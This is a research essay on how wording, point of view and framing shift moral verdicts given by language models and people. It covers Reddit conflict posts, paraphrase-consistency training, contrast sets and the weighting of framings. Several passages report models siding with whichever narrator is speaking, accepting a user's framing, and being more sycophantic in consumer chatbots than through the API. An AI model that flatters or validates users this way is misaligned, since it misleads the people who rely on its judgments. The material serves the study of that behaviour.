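Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond the models' self-disagreement of 4–13%. I think this slightly understates the effect. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict after surface edits nearly twice as often as it disagreed with itself. Self-disagreement is also measured across three runs, which have more chances to disagree than one new run has to depart from the majority. For a model that wavers between two verdicts, the new run departs from the majority only about a third to two-thirds as often as the three runs disagree. The 7.5% rate of verdict changes after surface edits should therefore be compared with roughly 3–6%, so surface edits probably do have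 a small effect.

The point-of-view effect is far above the noise by either measure. About 55% of those flips, or about 13% of the judgments on the point-of-view versions, changed whether the narrator was blamed.

These rates describe four models from 2024 and 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Newer models may be more or less sensitive.

### Changing the instructions

The researchers also varied the instructions but not the story. They compared asking for the verdict first, asking for the explanation first, and moving the instructions into the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model gets before the user's message). Verdicts matched between any two of these protocols only 67.6% of the time. Turning on reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped little, raising the share of verdicts that matched under all three protocols from 67.8% to 69.2%.

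They conclude that the protocol matters more than any change to the story. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the protocol test used equal numbers of four verdicts. "The other party is at fault" was the most stable verdict and made up 55.6% of the verdicts on the original posts, but a quarter of this sample. The sample therefore overrepresents cases whose verdicts change easily.

In a fourth protocol, the models got the story with no instructions, and 55% of verdicts on the original posts changed. The share blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2% across the whole protocol sample. Some of these changes may be classification error, since another model turned the free-form advice into labels and matched two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time. It agreed with them much better on whether the narrator was to blame at all.

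### Did the rewrites preserve the conflict?

Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them preserved the core conflict. This suggests that gross errors are rare, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. One reviewer reported smaller unintended changes in 19% of the rewrites and the other in 8%, but they agreed on which rewrites had these changes no more often than chance would predict.

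A printed example shows how a small change might matter. In the original post, the narrator's ex gave them a gaming chair and said after the break-up that they could keep it. The printed excerpt of the third-person version replaces "my ex" with "their partner", and nothing in it places the offer after the break-up. An offer made after the break-up is better evidence that the chair was a lasting gift. At least three of the four models changed their verdict on this post.

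The point-of-view versions also changed several things at once. The "first-person" version kept the original posts' first-person narrator but removed references to Reddit, ended by asking "Am I at fault?", and had the models choose from labels such as "At_Fault" instead of the forum's own. It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version, so the switch from "I" to "the main person" can't explain most of the effect. Being at fault is also different from being an asshole, since a careless driver can be at fault without being an asshole.

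A researcher could separate these influences by crossing three variables: the narrator's person, the answer labels, and whether a model has rewritten the text. The third variable needs a control in which the same model paraphrases the whole text without changing the point of view. Surface edits are a poor control because they change one sentence, while a point-of-view rewrite can change every sentence.

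### Evidence about the narrator's attitude

Even a perfect third-person rewrite might remove something relevant, because the instructions for that version asked for "clear and neutral language". A narrator who calls a partner's illness "her latest drama" reveals contempt, and a neutral rewrite would hide it. That contempt is part of the answer to whether the narrator is an asshole. It matters much less to whether the narrator should have cancelled the dinner, although it may still be a clue to the motive.

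Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites may subtly change how prominent intentions are, which can matter morally. Their results with persuasive remarks suggest that models respond to the narrator's attitude. In one post, the narrator questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 points. If human readers reacted similarly, most of the 15-point gap in the invented regression would reflect differences in conduct.

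Comparing two third-person versions could test whether verdicts flip because the rewrite drops the narrator's attitude. The first version reports the attitude as a fact ("he regards her illness as an act"), and the second leaves it out. If only the second changes the verdict, the models' verdicts depended on evidence about the narrator. If both change it equally, the grammar or the rewriting is responsible. A learner should remove an effect of grammar but keep an effect of attitude if the goal is to learn how people judge character.

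### Telling the story from the other side

Another kind of test gives a model each party's version of the same conflict and counts how often the model sides with the narrator. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to retell, from the wrongdoer's perspective, 1,591 posts in which the forum had sided with the original narrator. Eleven models judged the two versions separately, answering only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). On average, they answered "NTA" to both versions in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

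Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with 1,000 pairs on newer models in spring 2026. They compared the interface for programmers (the API) with the consumer chatbot. These are the shares of pairs in which the model said "NTA" to both sides:

| Model | API | Consumer chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
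| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The choice of interface can therefore double or halve the rate. A learner that collects verdicts through the API may get different verdicts from those the public receives.

It is less clear how much of this is siding with the speaker. "NTA" always favours the speaker, so a model that likes that label for any other reason gets the same score. A model that tossed a coin would say "NTA" to both sides 25% of the time, and one that said "NTA" at random 70% of the time would do so in 49% of pairs. It helps to count the pairs in which the model blames both speakers too. If a is the share of original posts that get "NTA" and b is the share of retellings that do, then

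(share of pairs with "NTA" twice) − (share with "YTA" twice) = a + b − 1

This is zero for the coin-tosser and +0.40 for the 70% model. It removes the part of the score due to random answers, but researchers still have to vary the labels, as in the tests of yes–no bias, to distinguish a preference for the speaker from a preference for the label.

Saying "NTA" to both sides can also be reasonable. In one pair from Klem and Peters, a 15-year-old asks about getting mad at their mother for leaving "to get drinks at a sports bar" without making dinner. In the retelling, the mother asks about "a much-needed night with my coworkers". The two questions are about different acts, so someone could consistently excuse both the teenager's anger and the mother's night out. The forum has a label for conflicts in which no one is at fault, but the test doesn't allow it. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem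 by keeping only posts in which GPT-4o judged the other person clearly in the wrong.

The retellings also differ in the information they give. The phrase "much-needed" gives the mother an excuse that her child didn't mention. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) audited the retellings and found that 52% had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. A model that treats each speaker's account as true may give opposite verdicts because the accounts differ.

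Cheng and colleagues put the prompts in the third person, which should help if the models are mainly trying to please the user. The rate at which GPT-4o answered "NTA" to both sides fell from 40% to 35%, while Llama-70B's rose from 67% to 68%. The same change cut the rate at which GPT-4o emotionally validated both sides from 69% to 29%. This suggests that the speaker's advantage in the verdicts comes largely from the content of the story or from a label preference, both of which remain in the third person.

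### How human readers respond

The evidence on human readers is thinner and mostly correlational. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) reviews work by Zhou, Smith and Lee that relates verdicts to language presenting people as victims or aggressors. *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2022) looks for text patterns associated with verdicts and predicts the verdict from the post with up to 62% accuracy. Neither result shows that the language causes the verdict, because people who really were victims will also tend to write like victims.

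Research on gender shows that a raw association can mislead. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* found that narrators who described themselves as male were more likely than female ones to be judged at fault. Because men and women might post about different situations, or report them differently, *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* matched men's posts with similar posts by women. It concluded that gender doesn't bias the verdicts. Matching still relies on what the narrators chose to write, so it can't rule out differences in what they left out.

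Randomly assigning readers to different versions of the same post would give better evidence of how the narrator's framing affects judgments. Each reader should see one version and judge it before seeing any comments. Researchers should also ask readers what they assumed about the other party.

### Rewriting as a remedy

A learner could have a language model rewrite every post in neutral language before anyone judges it. This takes little effort and would remove much of skilled writers' advantage. The rewritten posts would need new verdicts, since people gave the existing ones in response to the original posts.

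The main limit is that the rewriter has only the narrator's account to work from. If a narrator never mentions that his roommate had asked him three times to turn the music down, the neutral version won't mention it either. Rewriting may also make the omission harder to notice, because a calm, impersonal account sounds more complete than an angry one.

The rewriter also introduces its own biases. It might change "screamed" to "raised their voice" in every post, making all the shouting sound milder. Comparing rewritten posts won't reveal this bias because it affects them all. Using rewriters from different developers would reveal only the biases on which they differ.

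A safer procedure is to extract a list of the post's factual claims, including the narrator's stated attitudes, and have a person check it against the original. Several rewriters then write neutral versions from the checked list. Each reader judges either the original or one of the rewrites, assigned at random, so the learner can estimate the effect of rewriting instead of assuming that the neutral version is correct. If the other party is available, showing readers both accounts in random order helps more than any rewrite, because the second account can supply facts that the narrator left out.

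## Training moral judgment models to give the same verdict across paraphrases

Engineers can train a model to give the same verdict however a case is worded, instead of rewriting the case neutrally before anyone judges it. The two standard techniques are paraphrase augmentation and consistency regularisation, which engineers also use for many tasks unrelated to morality.

### Two techniques and one worked case

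Paraphrase augmentation works by adding training data:

1. Take a case that already has a label. In the invented survey, 70% of people approve of an act when they read that it "saves five".
2. Write rewordings of it, usually with a language model, and discard any that change the meaning. Suppose "kills one" passes this check.
3. Give each rewording the original label, so "kills one" also gets 70%.
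4. Train the model on all the versions.

Consistency regularisation instead changes the loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × divergence between the verdicts on a case and its rewording

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises different answers to the two versions. λ sets the weight of the second term. The rewording doesn't need its own label, because the second term only compares the model's two answers.

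Let s be the approval that the model predicts for the saving description and k its prediction for the killing description, with squared differences for both terms. If only the saving description has a label,

loss = (s − 0.70)² + λ(s − k)²

This is smallest when s and k are both 0.70, for any λ above zero. Augmentation gives the same result. In a real model, other training examples that contain "kills" would lower k, and λ would determine how strongly the penalty counteracts them.

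Now suppose the researcher has asked people about both descriptions and uses both labels:

loss = (s − 0.70)² + (k − 0.35)² + λ(s − k)²

The smallest loss now occurs where the gap s − k equals 0.35 / (1 + 2λ), with the midpoint fixed at 52.5%.

| λ | "Saves five" | "Kills one" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 35% |
| 1 | 58% | 47% |
| 3 | 55% | 50% |
| 10 | 53% | 52% |

When λ is above 3, the model predicts majority approval under both descriptions, although most people who read the killing description disapproved. An engineer who chooses λ for its test-set performance would also be deciding, without noticing, whether the model predicts approval or disapproval under the killing description.

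### The wording that supplies the label

Copying a label to a paraphrase treats the wording people originally judged as the standard description, usually by accident. If the survey had asked only about killing, the same program would have trained both predictions towards 35%. Copying readers' verdict on a forum post to a third-person rewrite likewise treats the narrator's own account as authoritative.

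Collecting a new label for each wording avoids this but brings back the conflict between 70% and 35%. A model trained with squared loss that must give both descriptions the same answer predicts the pooled figure of 52.5%, which matches neither group of respondents.

Some researchers choose the canonical wording on purpose. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs a clean prompt with the same prompt plus a cue that invites sycophancy. The researchers train the model to answer the prompt with the cue as it answered the clean one. This is reasonable when one version is the other with something improper added, but neither "saves five" nor "kills one" is the other plus a cue.

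Both techniques also rely on the check in step 2. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, used a strict version of it for models that score how well a robot has carried out an instruction. Three language models compared each paraphrase with the original, and any one of them could reject it. In a sample of 210, the check caught 24 of the 25 paraphrases that human annotators thought had changed the meaning, but also rejected 17 that the annotators accepted. However, it is easier to tell whether two instructions ask a robot to do the same thing than whether two descriptions give the same moral reasons.

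### Averaging when the model is used

A third option is to leave the model unchanged and have a program write several paraphrases of each submitted case, run the model on each and average the answers. This takes one query per paraphrase, which is a lot of extra computation if the model is scoring millions of answers to train another model. The advantage is that the separate answers remain visible. If they are 70% and 35%, the system can report the disagreement or abstain, which it couldn't do if the model had learned to output 52.5% for both paraphrases.

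As with prompts and judge models, averaging over paraphrases doesn't remove errors they share. Jeung and colleagues averaged each model's scores over paraphrases before comparing them with human scores from 1 to 5. For paraphrases that only replaced words with synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still off by 1.0 point on average and Gemini 3 Flash by 0.7. Yet Sonnet was far more consistent, giving the same robot both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) in 5% of cases, compared with 27% for Gemini.

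This "score crossing" rate would also be useful for moral verdicts, because it doesn't require choosing one wording as the original. But it rises with the number of paraphrases, so two studies' rates are comparable only if both use the same number.

### What the techniques achieve

The best direct comparison of augmentation and regularisation comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested how often these models score the better of two answers higher, before and after 28 kinds of change that should not affect the ranking. The changes include paraphrases, typing errors and some deliberately misleading additions. Each cell below gives accuracy on the original text, then on the changed text.

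| Questions | Standard training | Paraphrases added | Consistency penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy on both kinds of chat question, but it lowered accuracy on the original wording by 3 to 4 points. On safety questions, which are the closest to moral judgment, the drop shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8. But the regularised model was less accurate than the standard one on both the original and the changed text, so its smaller drop was not an improvement.

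Training on paraphrases mainly made the model more robust to kinds of change it had never trained on. The accuracy drop due to paraphrasing shrank only from 6.6 points to 6.4 on hard chat questions, and it grew slightly on reasoning questions. The regularised model lost accuracy on the original wording, but this didn't make it worse in use. When Wu and colleagues used it to improve a language model's outputs, those outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with outputs obtained using the standard reward model.

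Large recent models may have little left to gain on plain paraphrases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs, with and without extended reasoning. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 points. The remaining flips probably occur mostly on ambiguous cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found this pattern in their study of forum posts, and the models also gave inconsistent verdicts on those cases when the text was unchanged.

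### Stronger framings

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested three kinds of framing that go beyond paraphrase, using moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. The first narrates the scenario in terms of particular values, the second stresses short-term or long-term consequences, and the third makes one option more vivid. They built the framings to favour the option the model had not chosen at first. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped, with the rate for plain paraphrases in brackets.

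| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Vividness had no more effect than paraphrasing. On the moral dilemmas alone, only value-laden narration clearly changed decisions more often than paraphrasing did in all three models, and it is also the rewording least likely to leave the case unchanged. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". Whether the post is harmful surely bears on whether to censor it, so a model that changes its decision may be responding to a different case.

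Hwang and colleagues then tried to reduce the flips without retraining. Telling the models to evaluate objectively seemed to make the problem much worse, raising the flip rate to between 51% and 53%. The researchers interpret this as greater sensitivity to framing. However, two unrelated coin tosses differ 50% of the time, so the instruction may instead have made the answers close to random.

The VALIGN method has three parts. A prompt tells the model to step back from urgency and vividness and rely on its core values. VALIGN then adds to the model's internal state a direction taken from the model's description of its own values. Finally, it deletes the directions along which that state moves most when the time or vividness framing changes. The overall flip rate fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen.

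Accuracy on triage rose slightly or moderately in all three models. On role conflicts, it rose by up to 16.5 points in Qwen but fell by 5 to 14 points in Llama and, under the value-laden framing, by 19 points in Mistral. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the injected values may conflict with the obligations the task is about. The deletion step carries a similar risk, because the directions that respond to urgent *wording* may also represent real urgency, and deleting them would remove both.

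### Consistent but no more accurate

Consistency scores can mislead even when models haven't been trained to improve them. *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave twelve models a choice between two actions and checked whether they chose the same action after a swap. The swap exchanged the texts, the letters A and B, or the whole lines, so that each text kept its letter. Llama 2 13B mostly answered "B" on ambiguous dilemmas. This made it look very consistent when whole lines moved, because "B" still meant the same action, but it scored almost 80 points lower when only the letters moved. After correction for such habits, the models averaged 60.7% consistency on ambiguous dilemmas and 84.8% on clear ones.

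In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet found that consistency and accuracy moved in opposite directions during training. They tested whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma 4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical theory, then compared every pair of arguments in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Reinforcement learning then made the winning kinds of argument more likely.

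The researchers tested the model on other material before and after training:

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict flips when the options change places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepts the framing in a user's request for advice | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

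The model became more decisive and less affected by order, but slightly worse at fables and more likely to accept a user's premises. The training rewarded firm arguments and didn't directly reward consistent verdicts, so the drop in verdict reversals was a by-product. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to reach a verdict uses the easiest premise to find, which is the one in the prompt.

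Putting four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, produced the same pattern more strongly. Flips fell to 2.1% and acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%, although the examples also reduced siding with the narrator to 26.8%.

The changes in framing acceptance and fable accuracy are small, and the study covers one small model with a single training run per version. The model also scored its own acceptance of framing. A larger model's scores for the same answers showed a rise in acceptance of 4.3 points (95% interval 1.5 to 7.0), but the two models' scores often differed on individual answers. Still, the study gives good reason to test each nuisance separately, because resistance to one didn't carry over to another, or even from one task to another. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs,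 up from 29.9% before training.

### Small edits that should change the verdict

Training for consistency can also teach a model to ignore words that matter. Suppose people's approval of an act is 30 points lower when it kills a man than when it injures him. A very simple model represents this with one number, w, the amount by which the word "kills" lowers approval. If the training data also contain rewordings such as "saves five" and "kills one", the consistency penalty pushes w towards zero:

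loss = (w − 0.30)² + λw²

The best value of w is 0.30 / (1 + λ). The model's predicted difference between killing and injuring is 15 points when λ = 1, but only 3 points when λ = 9. A larger model can learn that "kills" adds a fact in one context and only rewords the case in another, but it needs training examples of both.

Contrast sets test for this kind of insensitivity. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to test items, usually changing the correct answer. In one example, a caption says that two similar dogs face each other in a picture, and changing "two" to "three" makes it false. A model gets credit for "contrast consistency" only if it answers every item in a set correctly. Across ten datasets, accuracy was up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. A contrast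 set can show that a model fails, but passing one doesn't prove that the model would handle other edits.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, made contrast sets for *Moral Stories*, a collection of short stories that end in a moral or immoral action. These are the results for a small classifier trained on the collection:

| Change to the story | Should the verdict change? | Correct verdicts |
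| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 99.6% |
| Different names or genders | No | 100% |
| Wording that suggests the wrong verdict | No | 71.7% |
| A few words that reverse the right verdict | Yes | 51.6% |

The classifier always gave the same verdict when names or genders changed, but did little better than chance when the morality of the act changed. On the 23 edits that replaced an object, such as changing a child's gift to her classmates from cigarettes to candy cigarettes, it was right only 26% of the time, so it usually kept its old verdict.

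The third row is harder to interpret. The classifier got 77% right when the rewording just asserted a verdict ("Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space"), but only 59% when it hinted at one, as when "throwing away children's clothes" became throwing away clothes "that could have gone to impoverished children". Fitzgerald acknowledges that the second phrase may describe a different situation, in which donating the clothes was easy. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be reasonable responses to new information.

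### Reporting both kinds of failure

Researchers who train for consistency should report two rates together. The false-flip rate is the share of equivalent pairs on which the model changes its verdict. The missed-change rate is the share of contrast pairs on which it keeps its verdict when it should change it. These are invented figures for four models, with contrast pairs that each contain one permissible act and one wrong act:

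| Model | False flips | Missed changes | Accuracy on contrast pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always says "wrong" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always says the opposite of the right verdict | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Usually judges correctly | 6% | 15% | 92.5% |

The first model is perfectly consistent but useless. If a model outputs "wrong" at random with a fixed probability, regardless of the text, the two rates add up to 100%. The total must therefore be well below 100% to show that a model's verdicts depend on the case. The third model shows why accuracy should be reported too.

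Plotting both rates for several values of λ would show how much one worsens as consistency improves. The edits in the two sets should be about equally long, because otherwise a model could score well by changing its verdict whenever many words change. The contrast pairs for this test should also stay out of the training data.

Researchers should collect new human judgments of the contrast pairs, since whoever wrote an edit may be wrong about its effect. The stories that Nie and colleagues collected from psychology experiments are a good starting point, because small changes to them had large effects on people's judgments. Nie and colleagues also collected 25 yes-or-no answers per story, so a researcher could check whether a model's approval changes about as much as people's does. This would catch a model whose approval stays the same when people's falls from 90% to 60%. Counting reversed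 verdicts would not, because most people still approve.

Some pairs don't belong in either the same-verdict set or the different-verdict set. If people disagree about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, for example, researchers have no defensible standard for saying whether a model that gives both versions the same verdict has missed a moral difference or correctly ignored a framing. They should report the model's flip rate on such pairs separately, without setting a target.

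## Which framings to average over, and with what weights

Researchers who want a single verdict on each case usually average over framings. The result depends on how much each framing counts, so "the average over framings" has no value until someone supplies the weights. In the invented survey, let w be the weight on the saving description and 1 − w the weight on the killing description. Then

approval = 0.70w + 0.35(1 − w) = 0.35 + 0.35w

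Equal weights give 52.5%, and a weight of 30% on saving gives 45.5%. The majority changes sides when w is about 43%.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, are unusually open about having to choose the weights. They gave 28 language models 1,367 moral scenarios, each in six question forms (three templates, with the two actions in either order). They defined a model's answer as

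P(action) = sum over forms z of P(action | z) × p(z)

where p(z) is the weight on form z. They say that choosing p(z) "falls on the analyst" and that different choices can lead to different conclusions. They weighted the six forms equally. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* used the same forms for 22 models in 2026, with ten answers per form and order, which again gives equal weights.

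Equal weights make sense for the two orders, since a bias towards the first option helps each action once. This argument doesn't extend to the templates, because we have no reason to expect one template's bias to be the opposite of another's.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose the researcher adds "ends one person's life" to the list, and it also gets 35% approval. Equal weights over the three wordings give 46.7%, so the majority now disapproves. Two more paraphrases of the killing description, also at 35%, lower the average to 42%. If a researcher has a language model write fifty paraphrases and averages them equally, the weight on each description depends on how often the model tends to produce it.

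The obvious repair is to group near-duplicates, give each group equal weight and divide that weight among its members. The figure then returns to 52.5% however many killing paraphrases the list contains. But someone has to decide where the groups end. Suppose the list has the two original descriptions and "one dies so that five live", which gets 40% approval:

| Where the third wording goes | Approval |
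| --- | --- |
| With "saves five" | 45.0% |
| In a group of its own | 48.3% |
| With "kills one" | 53.8% |

A similar problem arises when developers train reward models. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) borrow a requirement from voting theory that adding a near-copy of one candidate should not change the result. Their candidates are answers that raters compare, not wordings of a question. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model violates this requirement. In a demonstration with descriptions of Paris and simulated raters, the standard method scored romantic descriptions highest, but after they added near-copies to the data, it scored descriptions about art highest. They built the example to show the problem, and they don't estimate how common it is.

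Procaccia and colleagues' remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their illustration, the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, and the top-right answer has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy a tenth of a side away reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, for a total of 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone. They prove that such changes become negligible as the copy gets closer to the original.

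Applying this method to framings requires a measure of distance between wordings. Software that measures similarity of topic might place "saves five" close to "kills one", since both describe the same accident. A cut-off on distance also doesn't divide wordings into clear groups, because "saves five" may be close to "five live", which is close to "five live and one dies", which is close to "one dies", and so on to "kills one". *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026), which deals with the influence of near-identical posts, handles this by combining results over a range of cut-offs. Some difficulty remains, though. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) shows that one strong form of protection against copies can give two points vastly different weights even as the distance between them shrinks to zero.

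### Where the weights could come from

The weights in this table are invented, but each source of weights has its defenders and its own weak point.

| Source of the weights | Weight on "saves" | Approval | Who could shift the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A list, weighted equally | 50% | 52.5% | Whoever writes the list |
| Ordinary speech | 68% | 58.8% | Whoever publishes the most |
| The system's future use | 30% | 45.5% | Users, through their own wording |
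| Respondents' choice | 45% | 50.8% | Respondents who already favour one side |
| Worst case for the act | 0% | 35.0% | Anyone who can add a hostile wording |

Weighting every framing on a list equally requires no extra data and is easy for outsiders to check. It is most defensible when the researcher fixes the list before seeing any verdicts, because someone who can edit the list later can choose which verdict gets the majority. One way to build the list, perhaps, is to ask people on each side of the issue to write the same number of descriptions.

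Weighting framings by how often they occur in ordinary speech is attractive because people form and express their moral views in those words. But speakers choose words that suit their opinions, as Sher and McKenzie found when participants described a programme to a committee. Suppose people who approve of the act say "saves" 80% of the time and people who disapprove say it 50% of the time. The weight on "saves" is then 68% if 60% of speakers approve, but 62% if 40% do. Speakers' opinions therefore affect the result twice, through the verdicts and through the weights. People who write more also count for more, so an organised campaign could shift the weights.

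If one verdict has to serve every request, a natural choice is to weight each framing by how often it will appear in the system's future use. The resulting average has the smallest expected squared distance of any single figure from what people would say about each request as worded. However, this argument treats people's reaction to each wording as something to match, which is hard to reconcile with calling wording a nuisance. The developer must also forecast how people will phrase their requests, which Scherrer and colleagues consider difficult to model. If the developer updates the weights from records of use, a company that wants approval can send thousands of requests that say "saves" and make the verdict more favourable for everyone. Fixing the weights in advance prevents this, but they may go out of date.

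Respondents could set the weights themselves by reading both descriptions and saying how much each should count. They could also skip the weights and reconsider their verdicts directly. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) let people reconsider their choices about financial risk. Differences due to framing shrank, and people whose choices already matched across framings very rarely changed them. The experiment on morally equivalent cases in *Fallible but improvable* gives some reason to expect the same of moral verdicts. Asking for weights is riskier than asking for a second verdict, since someone who opposes the act can give more weight to the killing description for that reason alone.

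The last option is to judge by the worst case, which has a clear meaning when answers can be right or wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting a model's strict accuracy across paraphrases of a question as well as its average accuracy. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) trains models on the paraphrase that produces the worst answer, which raised their worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning.

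A worst-case rule for moral verdicts has to define "worst". The act has 35% approval under its least favourable description, but only 30% reject it when they read that it saves five. Neither acting nor refraining has a majority under its own worst wording, so the rule needs a default, and requiring only the act to pass favours inaction. Adding duplicate or flattering descriptions doesn't change the worst case, but a single hostile description can veto the act. The rule therefore suits a system whose users are likely to slant descriptions to get permission, provided that they can't also add descriptions of the alternatives.

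### A precedent from political science

*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, has the best worked example of choosing weights. It examines how much an average marginal component effect depends on the mix of other attributes. In its review of political science articles from 2014 to 2018, 88% of the conjoint studies drew every attribute from a uniform distribution, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text.

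Uniform draws can produce strange candidates. In an experiment by Ono and Burden, 1,583 people each chose between ten pairs of hypothetical politicians. Two-thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights. Among 296 real Republican legislators, one supported abortion rights and two were neutral. De la Cuesta and colleagues therefore re-estimated the effect of being a woman, using the characteristics of members of Congress as weights. These are the effects for congressional candidates, in percentage points:

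| Mix of other attributes | Effect of being a woman | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | −0.09 | −1.71 to 1.48 |
| Republican legislators | −1.98 | −3.54 to −0.42 |
| Democratic legislators | +5.69 | 4.13 to 7.25 |

The uniform mix hid a disadvantage for women who resemble Republican legislators and an advantage for women who resemble Democratic ones. Party accounted for less than a fifth of the difference between the uniform and Democratic figures. The rest came from many small contributions, such as 1.6 points from security policy, so correcting one attribute would not have been enough.

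The last two intervals are narrower than the evidence justifies. The original experiment had used uniform draws, so de la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to its data, treated the model as the truth and simulated experiments with realistic candidates. When they reweighted the original data instead, the intervals were much wider. For congressional and presidential candidates together, the effect was −2.87 points with the Republican mix (−6.39 to 0.63) and +2.84 with the Democratic mix (−0.20 to 5.87), and both intervals include zero.

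For presidential candidates alone, the weights hardly mattered. The effect was −2.42 points with uniform weights and similar with the other two. The general formula explains why:

change in effect = sum over profiles of (effect within the profile) × (target share − uniform share)

If the effect is the same in every profile, the sum is zero, because the differences in shares add up to zero. Gender interacted little with other attributes in the presidential contests.

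The formula also applies to comparisons between moral cases. In the crossed trolley design, approval of diverting exceeded approval of pushing by 30 points with the "save" question and by 14 with the "kill" question. If the "save" question has weight w and the "kill" question has weight 1 − w, the average gap is 14 + 16w points, which is positive for any w from 0 to 1.

If a framing shifts the ratings of all acts equally, the shift cancels when acts are compared, but it can still change whether a single act is judged permissible. The weights given to framings therefore matter more for a learner that applies a threshold than for a political scientist who estimates an effect.

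The analogy also fails because the weights represent different things in the two cases. A candidate's position on abortion is part of what the voter is judging, so the effects of gender in the two parties answer two legitimate questions. The saving and killing descriptions are supposed to present the same act, so 70% and 35% are competing answers to one question. Impossible candidates can mislead a study of elections, and records of Congress can show which candidates are typical. No records show which description of an act deserves the most weight, because even a description that nobody uses in conversation may be the clearest account of the act.

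Some conjoint studies have no natural target either, and de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend trying several. In a study by Peterson, belonging to the respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of selection by 61.8 points when each of the other attributes appeared 20% of the time, and by 38.4 points when each appeared 80% of the time. A researcher can likewise try different weights on the framings and report the weight at which the majority changes sides. If an act has 90% approval under one description and 75% under the other, no weights produce a majority against it. With 70% and 35%, the majority changes sides when the favourable description has 43% of the weight. With 55% and 20%, it changes at 86%, so anyone who claims majority approval has to defend weighting the favourable description that heavily.

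### Learning from people who don't switch

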